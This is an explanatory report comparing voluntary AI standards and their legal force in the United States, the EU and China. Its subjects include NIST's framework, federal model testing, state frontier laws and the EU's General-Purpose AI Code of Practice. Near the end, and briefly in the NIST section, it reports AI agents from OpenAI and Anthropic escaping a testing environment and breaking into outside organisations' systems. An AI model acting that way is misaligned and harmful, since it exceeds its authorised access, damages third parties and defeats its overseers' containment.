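# Voluntary AI standards in the United States, the European Union and China: why they differ and whether they can work together

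## What voluntary AI standards are and what it means for them to be interoperable

Voluntary AI standards are published requirements or recommendations for artificial intelligence that are not themselves legally binding. The United States, the European Union and China each issue them for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Some are technical specifications that include tests, while others are a few pages of commitments. They cover how developers keep records, explain what their models do, leave people in control and look for dangerous capabilities. A company that sells in all three places faces all three sets of standards, and much of its work to meet them is finding out where one test report or log will satisfy more than one set.

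No statute requires a company to follow a voluntary standard, but a company that ignores one may lose a contract, a legal defence or its permission to operate.

### Standards, codes and frameworks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application, with which compliance is not compulsory". It defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system.

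China uses the word "standard" more widely. Its national standards carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules distinguish mandatory product regulations from voluntary product standards, and both from conformity assessment, the procedures that test whether a product meets either. Under these rules, a GB standard is a regulation despite its title, and only GB/T documents are voluntary standards.

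The main international bodies that write standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union and the engineers' association IEEE. The United States, the European Union and China differ in who starts the work and who approves it. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes a US system in which industry leads through many private bodies under the American National Standards Institute, while the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly convenes and takes part. In China, the Standardization Administration and the ministries lead, though companies do most of the drafting.

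The EU sits between these. According to the recitals of the EU's regulation, national delegations make up two of its three standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, while companies and others join the third, ETSI, directly. The European Commission can ask these bodies for a standard that supports a particular law, which is called a harmonised standard. Only the representatives of national standards bodies may then decide whether to accept the request and adopt the text. According to Kerry, standards that the Commission initiates make up 20% of all standards in the EU.

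A code of practice sets out the conduct expected of a particular group, often including how its members can comply with a law. Governments and the experts they appoint usually write it, outside the standards bodies. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, gives the example of the code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments adopted in 2023. Companies can report on it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The same paper calls the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice a bridge until formal standards are ready.

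A risk management framework describes how an organisation should find, measure and reduce risks, and who in the organisation should be responsible for them. The organisation sets many of the thresholds itself. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the best-known American one, and TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has written another. Standards bodies also publish guidance of this kind, such as ISO/IEC 23894, so the three categories overlap.

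In practice, specifications, codes and frameworks give a company different evidence to show. A specification that includes a test produces a pass or a fail, a code produces a signature and a report on what the signatory did, and a framework produces a record of decisions that others may or may not find sensible.

### How much force a voluntary document can have

The weakest documents are only advice, which a company follows because its customers, investors or engineers think it sound. Political pledges can be just as weak. eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes an accord of 29 September 2026 in which the heads of major AI companies promised the White House independent audits and board-level oversight of their most advanced models. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties.

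A buyer can make a voluntary standard or guideline binding by writing it into a contract. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this the "power of the purse" when governments do it, and count procurement among the ways governments influence companies without commanding them. Under an American order of July 2025, for example, federal agencies may buy only models deemed ideologically neutral. A developer can ignore the criterion but will lose the federal government as a customer. The ICC wants public buyers to cite existing standards instead of inventing requirements. World trade rules do little to encourage this, because the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* leaves government purchasing specifications to a separate agreement.

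In court, a company accused of carelessness can point to a recognised framework as evidence that it took reasonable care. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, writes a version of this into law. It forbids certain uses of AI and presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise. Following a framework is not required for that presumption, but it can matter for a separate defence. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, through outside feedback, by following state guidelines or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

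So following NIST in Texas gives only limited protection, but that protection is worth having when a single violation that cannot be cured costs between $80,000 and $200,000. Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 act, which imposed a duty of reasonable care against discrimination, on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. Older guides tend to cite the 2024 act here, so their example is out of date.

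The EU goes further with the presumption of conformity, under which anyone who meets a harmonised standard is taken to meet the legal duties that standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before that, the Commission and the standards bodies assess whether the text matches the original request, and the text must satisfy the legal requirements. A company may choose another route to compliance, but it must then demonstrate full compliance itself. International standards do not carry this presumption on their own. The ICC notes that ISO or IEEE standards remain merely voluntary in Europe unless the European bodies adopt them.

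A voluntary standard comes closest to being compulsory when a licensing authority uses it as a test. China requires providers to register generative AI services offered to the public, and 988 had completed the process by July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026). The Chinese term, *bei'an*, literally means putting something on file, but the process demands more than that. Applicants must submit a security assessment, and much of what they assess comes from a recommended TC260 standard. No law makes that standard itself compulsory, but a provider that disregards it is unlikely to be registered.

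In each of these cases, the document's force comes from outside it, through a buyer, a statute, a reference in an official journal or an official's paperwork. The same text can therefore be advice in one place and close to law in another. NIST's profile, for example, is advice in most of the United States but part of a statutory defence in Texas. Comparing documents across borders therefore requires comparing both their wording and what gives them force.

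### Traceability, explainability and human oversight

Three terms appear in nearly all the documents, and one conversation can show how they differ. A passenger asks an airline's chat service for a refund, and the service refuses.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct where data, a model or an output came from and what happened to it. Here it means the airline can find out, weeks later, which version of the model wrote the refusal and which text of the refund policy the system had given it.

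Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of how a system works or why it gave an output. For example, a passenger denied a refund learns that the fare was non-refundable once the flight had left, and can check this against the ticket.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, interrupt, correct or stop a system. For example, an employee can read the exchange, grant the refund after all, and switch off the refund function if the same mistake keeps coming up.

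None of these guarantees the others. An airline may have complete logs but not know why the model misread the policy. It may also have an employee who can overrule the system but never sees the conversation.

### What "interoperable" can mean

Engineers and lawyers use "interoperability" to mean different things. Faveri and colleagues define technical interoperability as a connection between the infrastructures of several systems, services or platforms. For example, a common format for recording an image's origin lets one company's software read a record written by another's. They define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. For a developer, this means that evidence prepared for one set of rules can also be used for another. One kind of interoperability can exist without the other. Every program might be able to read the same origin record format,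 for instance, while each government requires the record to contain different information.

Faveri and colleagues treat overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, simplifying the landscape. A company deciding what to test and where needs finer distinctions. Trade law has terms for these, which a safety test report on a single model can illustrate.

If the rules were identical, a company would need the same report in all three markets. The WTO agreement encourages this because it requires governments to base technical regulations on international standards, except where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

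Under equivalence, the rules differ, but an importing government accepts compliance with the foreign rule because that rule achieves the same objective. The developer can therefore test to its home rule alone. Governments need only give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' regulations.

Under mutual recognition, a laboratory in the developer's home country can do the testing for a foreign market, and the authority there accepts the result. The two markets' rules may still differ, and the developer has to meet both. The foreign authority needs to trust the laboratory, and the WTO agreement names accreditation as one sign of competence. The WTO agreement encourages members to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but does not require them to do so. It also may not apply to a chat service offered online, because it covers products and such a service may not be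 one.

Regulatory interoperability requires less than any of these, because no government has to accept anything foreign. If two authorities both want to know how a developer tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks, the developer can submit the same well-documented set of tests to both. It can do this without the government action that equivalence and mutual recognition require.

The International Chamber of Commerce wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible. Its members would save money if they were, which is a reason for some caution, but not for dismissing the proposal. The larger difficulty is that the same text can have different legal force in different places. An ISO standard could be a contract term in Chicago, while in Berlin a company that followed it could be presumed to comply with the EU legal requirements it covers, once the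 European standards bodies had adopted it and the Commission had cited it.

### One model in three markets

To compare the standards, suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, and has built a chat service on it. The developer wants to offer both in the United States, the EU and China. This makes it a provider, a company that develops a model or system and offers it. An airline that puts the chat service on its website is a deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

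Few companies do exactly this. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Apple sells its devices in all three markets, but its AI features in China will keep their name and run on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports. TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) reports the same plan, citing Bloomberg.

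Apple's service also needed official clearance. The regulator's July notice, printed in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, lists it among seven registered generative AI services that run on phones (*网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息*, 2026). Tablets and laptops needed a further registration, which EconoTimes reported in November (*Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*, 2026). Smaller companies are subject to the same rules through the app store, where Apple has added a page for developers to file compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China (TechNode, *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China*, 2026).

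The use of Chinese models abroad comes closer to the example. People outside China already use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) report that in October 2026 DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax completed a Chinese registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Both articles rely on one social media account with ties to the state broadcaster. Days before the registration, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Under these rules, which were still a draft at the time, access through a website, an app or a programming interface would not be controlled, but transferring the model itself or installing it on foreign servers could be.

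The single model is thus a simplification, and a more natural one for a Chinese developer than for an American one. It is useful because it keeps the technology constant while the rules vary. It also shows what a company gives up if it follows Apple in switching models between markets. Test results apply to a particular model, so the company has to produce them again for the new one, but it can keep its procedures for handling incidents or training staff.

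### The usual summary

Most short accounts say that the EU stresses rights and human oversight, China stresses state control and traceability, and the United States prefers flexible risk management. The news outlet eNCA similarly describes three "paths": American pledges and executive orders, Chinese rules on how people use AI together with control of content, and a comprehensive European law.

This view has some merit, since the institutions do differ, as their ways of writing standards show. But the same report contains facts that don't fit it well. Xi Jinping said in 2026 that AI should be "always under human control", supposedly a European theme. Chinese regulations on AI companions, in effect since July 2026, aim to curb emotional dependency, and in September the European Commission proposed rules for children's use of chatbots with much the same aim. Meanwhile, the EU has delayed its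 rules for high-risk systems.

The summary's account of the United States holds only at the federal level. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI audits, one of which will bar unregistered persons, from 2029, from carrying out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, objected that California was creating its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both laws.

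The summary should be tested against the documents. It combines two claims, that the United States, the European Union and China ask for different things and that they back their requests with different degrees of force. If the first is true, their requirements on records, explanations, oversight and dangerous capabilities should differ in substance. If only the second is true, a developer could satisfy all three with much the same evidence, and the differences would lie in who may demand it and what happens when it is missing.

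## Which American documents apply and how far they bind

No single American document covers a frontier model. NIST, the federal standards institute, has written general guidance on managing AI risk, and a center inside it tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2026 the White House finished a separate framework for reviewing the most capable models, but did not publish it. All of these are voluntary. The duties that carry fines come from the states, mainly California and, from January 2027, New York. Some states also give NIST's guidance a legal role it lacks on its own.

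### The AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

Congress instructed NIST in a 2020 law to produce a voluntary framework for AI risk. NIST published version 1.0 of this framework, the AI RMF, in January 2023. It covers every kind of AI in every sector. Its core is four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which an organisation repeats throughout a system's life.

Under Govern, for example, the airline with the chat service sets its policies on AI and decides who is responsible for the service. Under Map, it writes down what the service is for, whom a wrong answer could hurt and which parts come from outside suppliers. Under Measure, it tests the service by choosing metrics, such as the share of refund requests that the service wrongly refuses, and tracking them. Under Manage, it ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, accept or avoid each one. Avoiding a risk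 can mean withdrawing the service.

NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. One outcome, for example, is that someone has the means and the responsibility to shut off a system that no longer behaves as intended. NIST sets no response time or pass mark for this.

The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job correctly and consistently. It should not endanger people, and it should withstand attacks and recover from failures. The organisation behind it should be open about it and answer for it, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its outputs mean. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the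 others. It acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict, as when a technique that protects privacy makes a model less accurate, and it leaves each organisation to decide how to make these trade-offs and how much risk to tolerate. Two developers can therefore both follow the AI RMF, find the same weakness in their models and disagree about whether to release them.

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies this structure to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks that such models create or worsen:

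- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, NIST's word for falsehoods that a model states with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenised outputs
- poor arrangements between people and systems, such as over-reliance
- damage to information integrity, including misinformation
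- weaker information security, including easier hacking
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- suppliers and components that nobody can properly trace or vet

The profile then suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to a subcategory of the AI RMF and to the risks it addresses. A developer can use it almost as a checklist, although NIST does not expect every organisation to take every action. The profile is dated in one respect, since its twelve risks include no separate entry for a model that acts against its developer's instructions. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

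NIST has also tried to connect the AI RMF to foreign and international documents. A NIST standards page describes two early crosswalks, which are tables that match the contents of one document to those of another. One covers ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. The other relates the trustworthiness characteristics to several documents, including the Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act. EU lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after that proposal, so this crosswalk is little help with the part of the Act that a model developer needs most.

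### The revision ordered in 2025

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the framework itself, this would most obviously affect a category under Govern that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The generative AI profile could lose more content if NIST applies the same instruction there, because misinformation is a large part of one of its twelve risks and environmental impact is another.

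Most of the evidence that a developer could use abroad comes from testing, documentation, security and the ability to shut a system down, and none of these is on the list of deletions. The list does not name harmful bias either, but NIST could interpret "diversity, equity and inclusion" broadly enough to include it.

More than a year after the Action Plan ordered a revision, NIST's visible work has mostly been on other things. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI RMF, along with a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and invited comments until 18 December. Neither the concept note nor the taxonomy is the revision that the Action Plan ordered. The 2023 and 2024 texts remain the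 ones to work from unless NIST replaces them, and a developer should record which version it followed.

The topic page's odd title reflects a change in official terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and NIST's November draft accordingly refers to "Agentic SI Systems". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new terms don't imply that the systems have become more capable. Anyone searching American documents now has to use both sets of terms.

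### Testing by agreement at CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and focused it on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its name has since changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its agreements and guidance from before that change carry the name CAISI.

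CAISI cannot require companies to hand over their models, so it relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. As announced, the agreements do not commit a company to hold back a model that tests badly. CAISI also does not issue a certificate that a developer could show to a customer or a foreign authority.

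CAISI can test publicly downloadable models, including Chinese ones, without the developer's agreement. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which it sharply criticized their security.

CAISI also has partners that build tests. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. Their first joint product, DualChem, appeared in October 2026 and consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. It is more worrying for a regulator that models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use.

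In February 2026 CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It encourages companies to develop standards for AI agents, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and funds or conducts research on how to secure and identify agents. The initiative is meant to produce standards and does not itself set any for developers to comply with.

### The 2026 order on early access

In 2026 the White House created a second route to government testing, which runs mainly through the security agencies. President Trump was due to sign an order on it in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

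The main change from the May draft was a shorter period of early access for the government. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days, that some industry officials had pushed for 14, and that the signed order allows up to 30. The other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, to the officials who must be consulted.

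Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up three steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

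The 30 days run before the release to those partners, not before the release to the public. News summaries tend to omit this detail. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, accurately but incompletely describes an order that asks companies to share powerful models with the government before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so a developer that goes through every step could wait more than 30 days before selling the model to the public, or less if the government finishes early.

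The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. It creates a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models cross the threshold. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. CAISI's remit is wider, so a developer may deal with both CAISI and the order's process.

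An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself impose duties on companies. This one also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Even so, observers doubted whether taking part would be optional in practice. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this as an open question, and by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement "de facto" licensing.

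That label goes further than the order's text, which sets no penalty for refusing. A company might still hesitate to refuse an agency that is also a possible customer. The framework has not been published, so it is impossible to judge whether it adds any pressure.

### A testing framework that few have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline of 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Rozen, the official did not explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Anthropic received an invitation to a meeting on the tests the next day, and OpenAI and Google reportedly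 did too.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive capabilities before wide release. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when Conner published his list of questions about it.

One of those questions, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, matters a great deal to companies with customers abroad. If it does, a company that joined might be unable to give European or Chinese officials the early access it gave Washington. The test results could be hard to reuse abroad in any case. The order provides for the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the process that produces them is classified, so a European regulator may not see the method and threshold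 and cannot give the results much weight.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the secret framework, as Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The White House had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this entrenches the largest laboratories, because they can prepare for a review whose rules their competitors have not seen.

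A company that knows the threshold can predict whether its next model will cross it and plan its release date and safeguards accordingly. An open-source developer needs that knowledge at least as much, since it cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. But most small developers' models are probably far below an NSA threshold for hacking ability, so for now not knowing it harms only a few ambitious ones.

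The administration has offered few explanations. When the White House announced the September accord with AI companies, the vice president repeated the administration's general position that it prefers working with the industry to regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). This preference explains why the framework is voluntary, but it does not prevent the administration from making the framework public.

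The order classifies the benchmarking process, which suggests a security reason for withholding at least part of it. Published tests of hacking ability could show an adversary what the government considers dangerous and what it can detect. There is also a technical reason. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test and their scores stop measuring the underlying skill.

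Both reasons justify hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who may apply, how long each step takes, what happens after a worrying result and whether a developer may contest it. The White House could publish those rules and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects more broadly to accepting AI's outputs because of faith in institutions rather than verifiable evidence.

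### How the voluntary documents gain force

The federal government influences AI developers most directly through its purchasing. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 told agencies to write the principles of the July 2025 order on ideologically neutral models into their contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documentation from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. Developers will find much of this paperwork useful in Europe too.

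A company can also bind itself to the AI RMF without meaning to. If it advertises that it follows the framework but does not, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive under ordinary consumer protection law.

Some states refer to the framework directly. The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, so any revision by NIST would change what counts for that defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. A 2025 Montana law requires deployers of AI systems that control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of the latest AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Taking account of a framework is much less demanding than complying with it, but a deployer must be able to show that it took the framework into account.

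California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. They do not have to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), but they must follow the framework they publish. A NIST recommendation therefore becomes a legal duty for a large developer that commits to it in its framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

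The California law also allows federal rules to substitute for its own requirements on incident reporting. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with suitable reporting rules, and a developer can then comply with the state requirements by following that document. Even a voluntary federal document could qualify.

New York's governor signed the state's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The legislature has since amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Because the two laws overlap, a developer can use most of its California documents in New York, though it will answer to a second regulator.

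The federal government would prefer fewer state AI laws. According to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, the June 2026 order builds on a December 2025 order about federal preemption, the principle that federal law can override state law. The December order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so developers must obey these laws until Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

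Congress could also make federal testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who did not. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

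## Which European documents apply and how far they bind

In the EU, the voluntary documents depend on a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which sets out duties in general terms. A company can show that it has met those duties by following a code of practice or a harmonised standard. The main document for general-purpose models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, since no harmonised standard exists for such models. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have one harmonised standard so far, and the rest are late.

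"Voluntary" therefore has a narrower meaning in the European Union than in the United States. Developers can ignore NIST's guidance without breaking federal law, but if they decline to sign the Code, they must still show the European Commission that they comply with the Act.

### From legal duty to voluntary document

Article 53 of the Act sets the basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

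The Act gives little detail on method. Article 55 does not specify which risks a provider should test for or who should do the testing. The Code supplies that detail. A provider that follows it produces evidence, such as completed forms and test reports, that it can show to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code has no penalties of its own, so any fine from the Commission would be for breaking the Act.

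The amount of computing used in training largely decides which duties apply. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. California's threshold for frontier models is 10^26, so a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls under the EU's strictest rules for models but outside California's frontier law.

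### How experts wrote the Code and what it contains

Independent experts wrote the Code, not the European standards bodies. There were thirteen of them, and they had input from more than 1,000 model providers, academics, rights holders, civil society groups and others, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, which relays the Commission's announcement. Four working groups discussed the text, and the experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, but it came out on 10 July, three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

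The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories to help them apply it consistently.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider records the model's design, intended tasks, performance and licence. Signatories also commit to answer, within 14 days, further questions from companies that build on the model, if those companies need the answers to understand the model or comply with the Act. Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory adopts a policy for following EU copyright law and works to reduce the risk that its model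 reproduces protected material.

The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. It is the longest of the three chapters. Under it, a signatory tests for dangerous capabilities, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and reports serious incidents. The developer with one frontier model for three markets needs all three chapters, while a small company with a modest language model needs only the other two.

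### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, so the list has shrunk. All seven companies that Euronews named are still on it.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright part an overreach. Its choice is a little surprising, because it accepted the chapter with the most demanding work and rejected the two that apply even to small providers. Its quarrel was evidently not with safety testing.

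Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

The major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either. The Act still applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that wants to sell its model in Europe therefore has to sign or show in its own way that it complies.

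### What a signature brings

The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for companies that sign the Code on whether they adhere to it. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) presents signing as a more predictable route with less paperwork. A signatory knows which documents the AI Office will ask for and roughly what should be in them. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

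Signing the Code does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's research service notes in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) that the Commission describes the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but that only the standards can provide the presumption.

The difference would matter most in a dispute, for example if the AI Office decided that a provider had tested its model too superficially. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the law would presume that its tests were sufficient, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise. A provider that had signed the Code could cite the Commission's finding that the Code is adequate. That is a good argument, but the provider would still have to make the case that its tests were sufficient.

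Nobody can currently obtain the stronger protection for a general-purpose model. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for a standard on such models, according to the Parliament's researchers. Given how long the standards for high-risk systems have taken, the Code is likely to remain the main route for years.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the Code covers. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

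### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

高 (2026) lists these powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order a provider to take corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from companies that build on a model and think its provider has not met its duties. For instance, a firm that builds a booking assistant could complain that it never received proper documentation for the underlying model.

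*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's frontier law. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (AFP, cited in KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

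The Commission has so far been short of staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small has to rely heavily on what companies send it, so the Code's standard forms and reports help it as much as they help the companies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. The digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic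 risk also received questions about Article 55.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

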